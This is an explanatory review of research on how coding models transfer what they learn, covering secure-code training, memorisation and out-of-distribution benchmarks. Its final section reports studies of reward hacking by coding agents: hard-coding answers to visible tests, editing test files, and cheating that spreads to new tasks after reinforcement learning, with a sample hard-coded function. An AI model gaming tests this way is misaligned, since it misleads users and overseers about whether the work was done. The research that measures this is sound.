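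1. A language model reads a tenth of KodCode, a public collection of 487,000 Python problems, and lists the weaknesses that a solution to each problem might contain. SecPI keeps the 1,327 problems with at least one.
2. DeepSeek-R1 solves each problem with an added instruction to identify possible CWE types, write working code and then make sure that the code has none of these weaknesses. SecPI saves both the reasoning and the solution.
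3. The target model trains on the problem, the reasoning and the solution, but without the security instruction. It learns to look for weaknesses when the user asks only for a program.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a greeting page in C. Before training, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen Team, inserted the user's name unchanged. When prompted to write secure code, it removed spaces from the name, which doesn't stop an attack. After training, the model's reasoning at first covered only how much memory the greeting needed. It then returned to the task, took into account that the greeting would appear on a web page, and identified CWE-79 (cross-site scripting). The model's code escaped the special characters.

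These are QwQ 32B's results on CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether programs work and whether they are secure, in per cent:

| | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 48.2 | 57.5 |
| Told to write secure code | 54.1 | 66.1 |
| Told to identify weaknesses first | 60.7 | 77.6 |
| After SecPI training, no instruction | 62.2 | 87.5 |

Dividing the first score by the second gives an estimate of the share of programs that were correct, whether or not they were secure. By this estimate, the share fell from about 84% before training to 71% after. The three other models that Wang and colleagues trained also wrote more programs that were both correct and secure after training, but fewer correct programs overall.

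On unrelated problems from *LiveCodeBench*, the training lowered scores by about 7 points for QwQ 32B and for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and raised them by about 2 points for the other two models. A developer who cares mainly about security might accept the lower scores.

### From injection to memory safety and back

To test transfer between weakness types, Wang and colleagues put 27 injection-related types in one group and 15 memory-safety types in another. They trained QwQ 32B only on problems whose listed weaknesses all belonged to one group, then tested it on the other. The table shows the paper's scores after training, with point gains in brackets.

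| Trained on | Tested on | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 73.3 (+8.9) | 51.3 (+26.0) |
| Memory safety | Injection | 89.3 (+24.8) | 68.8 (+39.3) |

These scores can't all be right, because the share of all programs that are both correct and secure can't exceed the share of correct programs that are secure. Swapping the two labels would remove the contradiction, but it would mean that the untrained model wrote correct programs for only 39% to 46% of these tasks, compared with about 84% on the whole benchmark. Both measures rose in both directions, which suggests that some transfer occurred, but the size of the gains is uncertain.

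In a smaller discrepancy, the abstract gives the gain from injection to memory safety as 9.9 points, while the table gives 8.9. The description of the experiment doesn't settle which is right. The table's figure is safer to use because it is reported with a score, and 9.9 may be a typing error. The paper also gives the fully trained model's score as 62.2% in one table and 63.2% in another.

The separation between trained and untrained weaknesses may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues selected problems by their listed weaknesses, but the reasoning in the training data can mention other types to rule them out. For example, a problem about memory use could come with a remark that cross-site scripting doesn't apply. They don't describe removing such remarks. A model trained on them has had some practice in considering the supposedly untrained types, though not in preventing them.

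On the other hand, the groups may differ more than their names suggest. All the training problems are in Python, which normally prevents the buffer errors that are common in C. The most frequent memory-safety type in the training data was excessive memory allocation, which has little to do with escaping a user's name to prevent injection. If training on such problems really improved a model's protection against injection, the model probably learned something more general than a set of specific fixes.

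Wang and colleagues also tested transfer between programming languages. After training on Python, the four models' share of programs that were both correct and secure rose by 4.5 to 14.0 percentage points in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. Across all languages, including Python, the gains were 7.2 to 14.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new languages, but a new language is an easier test than a new type of weakness. For example, the training data often included path traversal, in which a user asks for a file outside the permitted folder. A model that checks for this in Python can use the same idea in C.

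### New types with familiar tasks

Earlier methods such as SafeCoder take their training signal from a model's last layer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, found that in four of five models, signs of insecure code were easier to detect in an earlier layer. DeepGuard therefore combines the last four layers and trains a small added network to score secure programs higher than insecure ones. The training data is 803 pairs of programs covering nine types of weakness.

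When the model writes code, DeepGuard also makes tokens more likely if they were more common in the secure training programs than in the insecure ones, and less likely if they were more common in the insecure ones. It makes larger changes when the added network gives the prompt a low security score.

On the weakness types used in training, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose by 1.6 to 19 percentage points across the five models. Huang and colleagues also tested 12 tasks covering four types left out of training. They report that with DeepGuard, a high share of the correct programs were secure for all five models, while SVEN, an older training method, did worse on some models. This measure does not reflect any drop in the number of correct programs.

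Some of these tasks closely resemble tasks for trained types. One task for CWE-119, an untrained type, involves reading the value at an array position chosen by the user. The tasks for CWE-125, a trained type, involve the same thing, and the fix for both is to check the position. Another CWE-119 task involves copying text into a block of memory, much like a task for the trained type CWE-787. The nine remaining tasks cover input validation, loading untrusted data and file permissions, so success on them would be better evidence of transfer.

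DeepGuard's gains on the types of weakness it was trained on depended heavily on the change in token probabilities. Seed-Coder-8B wrote correct and secure programs 61.8% of the time originally, 80.7% with DeepGuard, and 61.5% with DeepGuard's training but without the change in probabilities.

This limits what the results can show about learning. In the folder example, DeepGuard lowers the probability of the `f` that starts an f-string, Python's syntax for inserting a name into text. The same change could make the insecure greeting page less likely, because its code also starts with an f-string, even if the model has learned nothing about why either program is dangerous. It could also make harmless f-strings less likely. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder-8B's pass@1 was 77.4% originally, 79.6% after the training alone, and 72.1% when DeepGuard also changed the token probabilities.

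### Whether the 40 types were really new

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, trained models to prefer secure code over their own mistakes. Their method, tree-like self-play, starts with a secure function. A language model marks each point where a programmer could easily have made an insecure choice, such as using C's `strcpy` instead of `strncpy`, which limits how much text it copies. The model being trained writes its own ending from each marked point, then learns to prefer the original function. The process repeats with the updated model.

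If y is the secure function and y′ is the version with the model's own ending, the loss that training tries to reduce is

log(1 + e^(−d)), where d = λ [log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − log(p(y′)/p₀(y′))]

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the model at the start of the round, and λ controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when training makes the secure function more likely relative to the alternative. Because both programs begin with the same code, the probabilities for that part cancel, and only the code after the marked point affects the loss. The method doesn't check that the model's own ending is insecure, so some pairs may teach the model to avoid acceptable code.

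To test for transfer, Chen and colleagues trained three models on C and C++ code covering 110 types and counted the weaknesses in programs for 40 others:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tree-like self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 in 51 files | 50 in 44 files | 34 in 27 files |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 in 26 files | 58 in 39 files | 26 in 21 files |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 in 29 files | 56 in 46 files | 32 in 27 files |

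It isn't clear that the 40 types were absent from the training data. The paper first describes the test set as 150 samples representing 40 "different, previously unseen" types. This would fit a split of the 150 types in DiverseVul, the source of the C and C++ code, into 110 for training and 40 for testing. But the paper later says that the researchers tested all 40 types in CodeQL's standard benchmark, and it describes these types as widely recognised as critical. A list chosen for importance would probably overlap with 110 types from real C and C++ projects. Without lists of the types in the training and test sets, the result is only tentative evidence of transfer.

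Even if the tested weaknesses were all left out of training, only CodeLlama shows a clear improvement over the untrained model. If each of the 150 samples produced one file, CodeLlama's share of files with weaknesses fell from 34% to 18%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The two Qwen models had only five and two fewer such files. The 24.5% reduction reported in the abstract is close to the average reduction in weaknesses across the three models, and most of that average comes from CodeLlama's 47% reduction.

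The scoring also makes the results less certain, because Chen and colleagues had a language model look for weaknesses in the C and C++ programs and counted them whether or not the programs worked. A model that writes shorter or incomplete code could therefore appear more secure. This could also partly explain why ordinary fine-tuning seemed to make both Qwen models less secure, since the same training greatly improved their HumanEval scores. If they wrote more complete programs, there was more code that could contain a weakness.

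The paper also claims that training on C and C++ transferred to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby, but its results are not reliable evidence of this. The table for this test lists the same counts for CodeLlama that the text reports for C and C++: 115 before training, 103 after a simpler form of self-play and 94 after the full method. Two different tests are very unlikely to produce three identical counts.

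Chen and colleagues report that their method works well for cross-site scripting, where the mistake and its effect are close together in the code. They find that it does worse on out-of-bounds reads and on the use of memory after a program has released it, because an early decision may cause harm only many steps later.

### Looking up the weakness when it matters

Retrieval systems such as RESCUE and SEEK look up security knowledge when the model is used instead of training it into the model. For the greeting page, such a system might add a note about escaping user names to the prompt. Developers can update this information without changing the model's weights, as they can with documentation for a changed function.

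With retrieval, the model no longer has to apply a fix for one type of weakness to another, but the system has to find information about the right weakness. A request for a greeting page doesn't include the term "cross-site scripting", so a search based on its words may return only general advice on web pages. To test transfer in such a system, researchers would have to remove all the entries about one type of weakness and check whether the remaining entries still helped with it.

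Wang and colleagues told QwQ 32B exactly which types of weakness mattered for each task. This was the most effective prompt they tried, and it suggests how much perfect retrieval could achieve. Users rarely know which types matter, but a trained model can look for weaknesses without being told.

Other methods applied at the time of use can also work better than training for some models. CodeGuard+ restricts the code a model can generate. In Huang and colleagues' tests on weakness types included in training, it produced more programs that were both correct and secure than DeepGuard did with the two DeepSeek-Coder models, but fewer with the other three models.

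### Why SecPI seems to transfer further

SafeCoder showed almost no transfer to types of weakness left out of training, while SecPI appears to show a substantial amount. The best-supported explanation is that SecPI trains the model to follow a procedure, going through possible weaknesses each time. SafeCoder rewards the particular tokens that make a program secure, so a model can learn to write `escape` in web pages without learning to account for what a user might enter.

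The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues changed the training problems. In every case, the teacher model received the same instruction to look for weaknesses. The gains for QwQ 32B on CWEval, in percentage points, were:

| Training problems | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | −2.3 | +7.5 |
| Practical problems without a security risk | +7.6 | +25.9 |
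| Practical problems with a security risk | +14.0 | +30.0 |

Most of the gain in the share of correct programs that were secure came from training on practical problems unrelated to security. The model can't have learned many specific fixes from these problems, but it still learned from the reasoning how to search for weaknesses.

A second experiment supports this explanation. When the instruction named the correct types of weakness, the teacher produced much less effective training data than it did with the usual instruction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher taking the named weaknesses as given and skipping the search, so the trained model had no example of how to find a weakness by itself.

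A procedure for finding weaknesses helps only if the model has already learned about them. SecPI's models are reasoning models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, while those in SafeCoder's transfer test had at most 7 billion. In SafeCoder's tests, prompting an instruction-tuned CodeLlama-7B to write secure code raised its share of secure programs only from 63.1% to 64.9%. QwQ 32B improved far more when prompted to identify weaknesses first. Training it on its own reasoning also raised its share of programs that were both correct and secure by 8.6 percentage points. So some of the gain came from more frequent use of what the model had already learned, not from a stronger teacher.

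The difference between the base models could explain much of the difference in transfer. Training QwQ 32B with SafeCoder's method and comparing it with the SecPI-trained version, on weakness types that neither version was trained on, would show how much SecPI's procedure adds. The stronger base model is probably not the whole explanation, because the teacher experiments used the same base model throughout and still found large differences between kinds of training data.

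A simpler explanation for some of the transfer is that the same fix can work for both trained and untrained weaknesses. This probably accounts for any success of DeepGuard on the array tasks, where the untrained weakness needs the same check as a trained one. It explains less of SecPI's results, because escaping a user's name and checking an array position are different operations. But both are ways to guard against untrusted input, and a model could learn to do that without learning to look for weaknesses in general.

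Tests on weaknesses that don't depend on input could show whether a model has learned only to distrust the user's input or to look for weaknesses in general. Testers could ask a model trained only on injection and memory safety to create an encryption key or a random password. Distrusting input wouldn't help it choose a long enough key or a secure source of random numbers, but a general search for weaknesses might.

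## Whether practice on one kind of task extends to others

In the security experiments, researchers left some types of weakness out of training and then tested the models on them. They can use the same design for ordinary programming by choosing which tasks a model practises and then testing it on tasks that differ in a known way. They can also train two copies of one model differently and compare them on the same test tasks, so that a difference in scores can't be due to one copy getting harder tasks.

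### Withholding one kind of program

Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SimSCOOD*, fine-tuned four models, all now outdated, to write programs from descriptions and to fix bugs. Each time, they removed about 3% of the training programs and tested the model on programs of the kind they had removed. They chose these programs in several ways:

- by length, removing the shortest programs, the longest, or a narrow band in between
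- by syntax, removing every program with a certain element, such as the value `true`
- by meaning, using another model to sort the programs into 35 clusters and removing one cluster

A copy of each model was also fine-tuned on all the data. The table shows the score of CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters, on the withheld kinds of program, as a percentage of the score of its copy trained on all the data. LoRA trains only a few added weights.

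| Withheld programs | Training all weights | LoRA | LoRA, with half of them put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium length | 50 | 71 | 96 |
| Shortest or longest | 5 | 26 | 102 |
| A certain element | 48 | 69 | 79 |
| A certain meaning | 40 | 56 | 84 |

Withholding programs of middling length did the least harm, probably because the model still practised on slightly shorter and longer ones. In bug fixing, withholding an element of the language did by far the most harm. CodeT5+ kept only 21% of its score with full training and 37% with LoRA. Restoring half of the withheld programs, only about 1.5% of the training data, recovered most of the loss in most cases. A developer who knows which kind of task is missing may therefore need few examples of it.

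As in the security tests, the models' pretraining data included similar programs. The results therefore show that fine-tuning on one set of programs doesn't reliably help a model use what it learned about other programs in pretraining.

The scoring probably exaggerates the losses. Hajipour and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it matched the reference token for token, and even when trained on all the data, the models did so for at most 28% of descriptions. A model trained only on programs without `true` may write a working program that avoids it, which would count as a failure. The percentages for each kind of program may also depend on only a few exact matches.

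### Training a few added weights

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so that the layer uses

W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain only 64,000. Training changes B and A but not W.

When trained on all the data, CodeT5+ reproduced about 25% of programs exactly with either method, so LoRA worked just as well for learning the task. On withheld programs, LoRA did better in all 20 comparisons that Hajipour and colleagues report. They attribute this to LoRA's frozen weights, which preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. Models trained with LoRA also used the withheld elements more often, which supports this explanation.

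However, training only a few weights doesn't always protect a model's other abilities. CodeUpdateArena also trained only small added matrices, and two of its models still got much worse at unrelated tasks.

### Practice on a benchmark and its altered versions

Zhang and colleagues trained models on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the other 228 tasks, both in their original form and with one element of the logic changed. One of their rewrites of an MBPP+ task shows how small the change can be. The original asks for a number in binary, so 8 becomes "1000". GPT-5 first changed the reference solution so that it reverses the digits:

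```python
return bin(n).replace("0b", "")   # original
return bin(n)[2:][::-1]           # rewritten
```

Given 8, the rewritten function returns "0001". GPT-5 then changed the description to ask for the digits in reverse order, and otherwise kept the wording as close to the original as possible. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original task but failed the rewritten one.

Zhang and colleagues summarise such failures in a harmful memorisation index:

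HMI = S × max(0, 1 − A′/A)

A is the pass rate on the original tasks and A′ is the pass rate on the rewritten ones, so the second factor is the proportional drop in pass rate. S is the average similarity between the model's answers to the rewritten tasks and the solutions to the original tasks. Half of S comes from comparing the programs' structure and half from the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other. Identical programs score 1.

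The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning and with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the reference solutions. PPO rewarded any program that passed all the tests and limited how far the model could move from its starting point. The table's pass rates on rewritten tasks are derived from the reported losses.

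| | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Proportional loss | Similarity | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9% | 16.2% | 0.373 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.6% | 15.4% | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 26.8% | 17.1% | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.080 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 63 original tasks and 35 rewritten ones. The relative drop is 1 − 35/63, or 0.444, and multiplying it by the similarity of 0.409 gives 0.182. None of the test tasks was in the training set, so the model can't have memorised their solutions during this training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model relied more on learned patterns or adapted less well to changed requirements.

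The pass rates give little support to this conclusion. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved four more original tasks and two fewer rewritten ones out of 228, and chance could easily produce such differences. The index rose by a factor of 2.5 mainly because similarity more than doubled. Training on reference solutions should raise similarity anyway, because the model learns to write in the benchmark's style. PPO doesn't reward that style, so its low index is not surprising either.

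Even a correct answer will often resemble the old solution, because the rewritten solutions keep most of the old structure. The main index averages similarity over all answers, including correct ones, so a high score isn't always a fault. The trap rate in *AlgoBench* avoids this problem because it uses only wrong submissions.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a version of the index that adds up similarity only where a model solved the original task and failed the rewritten one, then divides the total by the number of original tasks it solved. If a model solves five originals and fails two of their rewrites with answers that score 0.8 and 0.3 for similarity, the index is 1.1/5, or 0.22. This is a better measure, but a wrong answer could still resemble the original solution only because the correct solution to the rewritten task does too. Comparing each wrong answer with both solutions, as Liang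 and colleagues did with remembered bug fixes, would help show when this is the reason.

### Model size and the kind of change

Larger models generally adapted better to rewritten tasks. On MBPP+, the proportional loss of the general Qwen2.5 models fell from 27% with 0.5 billion parameters to zero with 32 billion. On the harder BigCodeBench, it fell from 58% with 1.5 billion parameters to 39% with 32 billion. The larger models' answers were often at least as similar to the old solutions as the smaller models' answers were. Someone who measured only text overlap would have concluded that the larger models relied more on memory, even though they adapted better.

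The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell most, from 73% to 55%, on MBPP+ tasks where the rewrite changed a condition or limit, such as the step size of a loop. It fell from 75% to 71% where the rewrite swapped one function for another, and rose from 72% to 76% where the rewrite reversed the logic, for example by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. Each group had only 52 to 86 tasks, so only the drop for changed conditions or limits is large enough to stand out from chance variation.

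The researchers had GPT-5 reword the original tasks without changing their requirements, to check whether its wording had caused the drop in scores. The largest general model solved 44.0% of the original BigCodeBench tasks, 40.7% of the reworded tasks and 27.0% of the tasks with changed logic, so wording explains little of the drop.

The new tests might explain more of the loss. The reworded tasks kept their original tests, but the tasks with changed logic needed new ones. On MBPP+, the researchers reused the old test inputs and calculated new outputs. On BigCodeBench, they had to build new tests, which may be stricter or check details that the description leaves out. This could be one reason the average loss was 46% on BigCodeBench but only 12% on MBPP+. Running the new reference solutions confirms only that the tests accept those solutions, so the tests could still reject other correct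 programs.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) examines a separate question, whether a model has seen a task in training. It compares two versions of the open model Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had trained on the target code. Given just the first line of a Python function, with its name and inputs, the version trained on that code reproduced the function's behavior more often than the overlap between its text and the original would suggest. A measure of text similarity, such as S, can therefore miss a function that the model remembers but writes differently. But further training can also make a model better at guessing what a function should do, so the comparison is clearest when it includes a matching set of functions that neither version has seen.

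### Harder scenes, combined skills and new motion

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested transfer over several distances within one subject. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to write simulations of bouncing balls. Each task describes a scene, such as a ball in a rotating triangular box, and asks for a Python function that returns the ball's position at any given time. The function must work out when the ball reaches a wall and then reverse the part of its velocity that points into the wall:

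v′ = v − 2(v · n)n

where v is the velocity before the collision, v′ is the velocity after it, and n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the wall. For example, a ball that hits a fixed vertical wall with velocity (3, 4) leaves with velocity (−3, 4). If the box is moving or rotating, the program also has to calculate where the wall is when the ball arrives.

The training set had 1,000 tasks for each of six kinds of scene, all at the lowest difficulty: a spinning ball, a rotating box, a moving box, gravity, several boxes, and several balls. The model earned a reward only when its program passed every test. It solved almost no training tasks for about 200 steps, and then its success rate jumped to about 70%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

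These are the results on new scenes after training:

| Test scenes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, basic | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard | below 10% |
| Two kinds combined | 60–70% |
| Special repeating motion | near 0% |

The model solved almost none of the harder or combined scenes before training, so the benefit of practice on basic scenes extended well beyond basic scenes. The harder scenes had faster balls and smaller boxes with more sides, which made collisions more frequent.

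The falling scores don't show exactly where transfer stopped, because the harder scenes are harder for any model. GPT-5, which didn't have this special training, solved about 80% of the basic scenes with several balls but only about 10% of the medium ones. A better comparison would be a copy of the small model trained on the hard scenes, like the copies in *SimSCOOD* that were trained on all the data. If that copy also failed, the cause would be the model's limited ability rather than how much the hard scenes differ from its training.

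The combined scenes give the clearest evidence of transfer. In one combination, the box rotated and moved at the same time, though the model had practised these effects only separately. The model succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. If it succeeded with each effect 78% of the time, about the middle of its range on basic scenes, and the failures were independent, it would succeed with both about 61% of the time. This suggests that combining the effects added little difficulty. Sun and colleagues think skills combine well in programming because a model can join the code for one effect to the code for another. In earlier research on mathematics, models had combined skills much less successfully.

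### Why the repeating motion is hard to interpret

The last test used scenes in which a ball repeats the same path forever. In a fixed square box, for example, a ball moving straight at the middle of a wall bounces back and forth along one line. Sun and colleagues also designed rotating scenes in which the timing makes the motion repeat. They argue that the model failed because these scenes require it to discover a principle it did not learn from its practice.

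However, a correct general simulation would also handle a repeating path, because the laws of motion are the same. Recognising the repetition is a shortcut, but it isn't necessary. The trained model may have failed because its programs were only approximate. The automatic check allowed an error of 50 pixels by default, so a rough program may have passed on basic scenes.

The test format also changed. The repeating scenes required positions at a list of evenly spaced times and were scored on whether the motion stayed in step over whole cycles. Small errors can build up over many collisions, and a model could also have trouble with the new form of the request. Testing basic scenes in the same format would show how much of the failure came from the new motion.

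### Practice that makes another task learnable

Sun and colleagues also studied transfer in a setting where the model was unlikely to have memorised solutions. They invented a small programming language based on the puzzle game Manufactoria. A program receives a row of coloured symbols, such as RBRRR for one red, one blue and three reds. It can remove the symbol at the front or add one at the end, and it must accept or reject the row.

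In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any row that contains a certain sequence, such as BRRR. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote a program that rejected every row starting with R, including RBRRR, which contains BRRR. After training, its program skipped the first R and kept searching. If a B interrupted a partial match, the program treated that B as the possible start of a new match.

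The untrained model had failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each, so a reward for passing every test gave it nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of tests passed, then returned to the stricter reward. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about another 450 steps before its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. It did just as well on 100 test puzzles from the same family, so practice with some sequences extended to others.

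In another experiment, the researchers compared two kinds of preparation for this family. Two copies of the model first learned the same basic puzzles. One copy then practised matching whole rows to a pattern, such as RBR repeated any number of times with an optional B at the end. The other practised reading rows as binary numbers and accepting those above a certain value. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult for existing models. Both copies then trained on the search for a sequence. The copy that had practised patterns mastered it almost completely, while the copy that had practised numbers made little progress.

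Both pattern matching and sequence search require a program to keep track of how much of a match it has found, but comparing numbers doesn't. This suggests that a shared method matters more for transfer than similar difficulty, much as SecPI's general search for weaknesses carried over further than SafeCoder's particular fixes. But the evidence comes from only one pair of preparatory tasks and one final task. Both copies of the model also trained on the final task, so the experiment shows that the right practice can make a new task easier to learn, not that the model could have solved it without practising it.

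### Training on near misses

A developer can also try to make practice more useful by concentrating on the small details that decide whether a program works. Fan, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIT*, call this fault-aware fine-tuning. For each correct program in a training set, a stronger model writes a similar one with a subtle mistake. For the second-largest distinct number, the pair might be:

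```python
return sorted(set(xs))[-2]   # correct
return sorted(xs)[-2]        # near miss
```

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the correct program the same weight. Fault-aware fine-tuning gives more weight to the parts that differ from the near miss, here the `set` and its brackets. The extra weight depends on how well the model already tells the two programs apart:

w = 2 − |(c − m) / (c + m)|

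Here c is the average probability that the model gives to the differing parts of the correct program, and m is the same average for the near miss. In both averages, tokens that changed count twice as much as the other tokens on the line. Tokens in the differing parts have a weight of 2 when c and m are equal, and 1.2 when c is 0.9 and m is 0.1. All other tokens have a weight of 1, and the model is never trained to write the near miss.

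The weight is also 1.2 if c is 0.1 and m is 0.9, because the vertical bars remove the minus sign. Oddly, this means a model that strongly favors the mistake gets less correction than one that favors neither option.

The table shows pass@1 scores, in per cent, for SemCoder-S, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. DPO, another method that uses both programs in each pair, trains the model to prefer the correct one, similarly to the tree-like self-play used for security.

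| | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.3 | 79.6 | 48.5 | 16.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.9 | 80.7 | 47.1 | 16.2 |
| DPO | 81.7 | 81.0 | 47.9 | 16.2 |
| Fault-aware fine-tuning | 83.5 | 83.1 | 48.9 | 20.3 |

The individual gains are small. On HumanEval, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is six tasks out of 164. But Fan and colleagues tested seven models on these benchmarks and on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests, and fault-aware fine-tuning scored higher in 41 of the 42 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share tasks and several of the models are related, but such a consistent result is still unlikely to be due to chance.

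Fan and colleagues attribute 64% to 73% of the newly solved HumanEval tasks, depending on the model, to better handling of the kind of detail that the training emphasised. In one task, a program must return the position of the last element that is smaller than the one before it. SemCoder-S originally returned the position one place too early. Fault-aware fine-tuning corrected this, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't.

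These results show improvement on general benchmarks, but not transfer to new kinds of mistake. The stronger model could introduce any kind of mistake, so the training pairs probably included many errors of the kinds found in the tests. If the training data also contained versions of the benchmark tasks, the extra weight could have helped the model memorize the decisive parts of their solutions.

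More varied practice doesn't guarantee transfer either. The models fine-tuned on GeneBench's complicated programs still did worse on such programs than on the originals. For fault-aware fine-tuning, a direct test would be to leave one kind of mistake, such as returning a position that is off by one, out of the near misses. If the trained model then made fewer of these mistakes in new programs than a copy with ordinary fine-tuning, it would have learned to handle details more accurately in general.

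## Whether test cheating, and training against it, spreads to other tasks

Reinforcement learning rewards a program for passing its tests, so a model can also earn the reward by test cheating, which means making the tests pass without doing the task they should check. Suppose a model has to return the second-largest number in a list and can see two of the tests. It might write this:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
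    if xs == [4, 9, 7, 1]:
        return 7
    if xs == [3, 8, 5]:
        return 5
```

The function passes both tests but returns nothing useful for any other list, so test cheating is itself a failure to carry over. A memorised `sorted(xs)[-2]` carries over further, because it works for every list until someone changes the task.

A wrong program that passes the visible tests isn't always a cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Countdown-Code*, a program that had to add up the time covered by several intervals. It used a general method but handled overlaps wrongly, and it passed because the visible tests contained no overlaps. They count this as an ordinary mistake because nothing in the program refers to the tests. The workarounds that models wrote after an edit to a function aren't cheating either, since those programs did what the user asked.

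### Cheating on tasks that have a solution

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from *LiveCodeBench* and a test file the agents could read and edit. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, to catch programs like the one above. Language models also judged the solutions, and a person reviewed the suspicious ones.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 three times, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times, and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that these agents cheated mainly when honest work couldn't succeed.

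Hidden tests were a useful but imperfect check. Four programs that didn't cheat passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's programs used shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general, but still passed every test, including the hidden ones.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that no correct program can pass. If the task asks for the second-largest number, for example, a changed test might expect 9 for [4, 9, 7, 1] instead of 7. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any contradiction. An agent that passes must therefore have cheated, so researchers don't need to interpret its program to find out.

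The benchmark takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changes their tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected answer. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the changed tests on the official fix and on the unfixed code, and discarded a change if either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The LiveCodeBench tasks skipped this check because they had no standard solutions to run.

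GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off *LiveCodeBench* tasks. Stricter prompts also reduced its cheating much less in SWE-bench's whole repositories than on *LiveCodeBench*'s short problems, although the two settings used different agent programs. On the conflicting *LiveCodeBench* tasks, its cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strict instructions described above. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

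Letting agents end the task by asking for human help worked better in repositories, where it cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. It had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the cheats recorded on these tasks, the model corrected a wrong test, which a user might want even though the instructions forbid it. A single cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing the same model before and after training is more informative.

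### From an arithmetic game to ordinary programs

Khalifa and colleagues made such a comparison using a small arithmetic task. The model has to combine a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, into a target number, using each one exactly once. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test. Because it can alter both files, it can pass the test without solving the puzzle. The researchers can check the arithmetic themselves, so they know when the model has cheated.

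Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, and only two learned to cheat. For the other six, they then added fine-tuning on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, contained cheats that nobody had asked for. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles by the end of its reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

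To test whether the cheating spread, the researchers gave three of the trained models HumanEval tasks with up to three visible tests, then used GPT-5 nano to check the programs that passed for cheating. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 3% to 38%. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's increase came from reinforcement learning, which raised its rate from 3% after fine-tuning to 17%. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

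The method of cheating also changed between tasks. Qwen2.5-7B almost always altered the test on the arithmetic puzzles, while on HumanEval the models hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward, since models that had only learned to copy one trick would not use a different one elsewhere.

The cheating rate counts only programs that pass the visible tests, so it would also rise if a model wrote fewer honest solutions. That can't explain most of the increase, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have had to lose about 94% of its honest passes for its rate to rise from 4% to 41% this way. The exact rates are less certain, because human annotators agreed with GPT-5 nano on 75% to 96% of the HumanEval programs, depending on the model and training stage.

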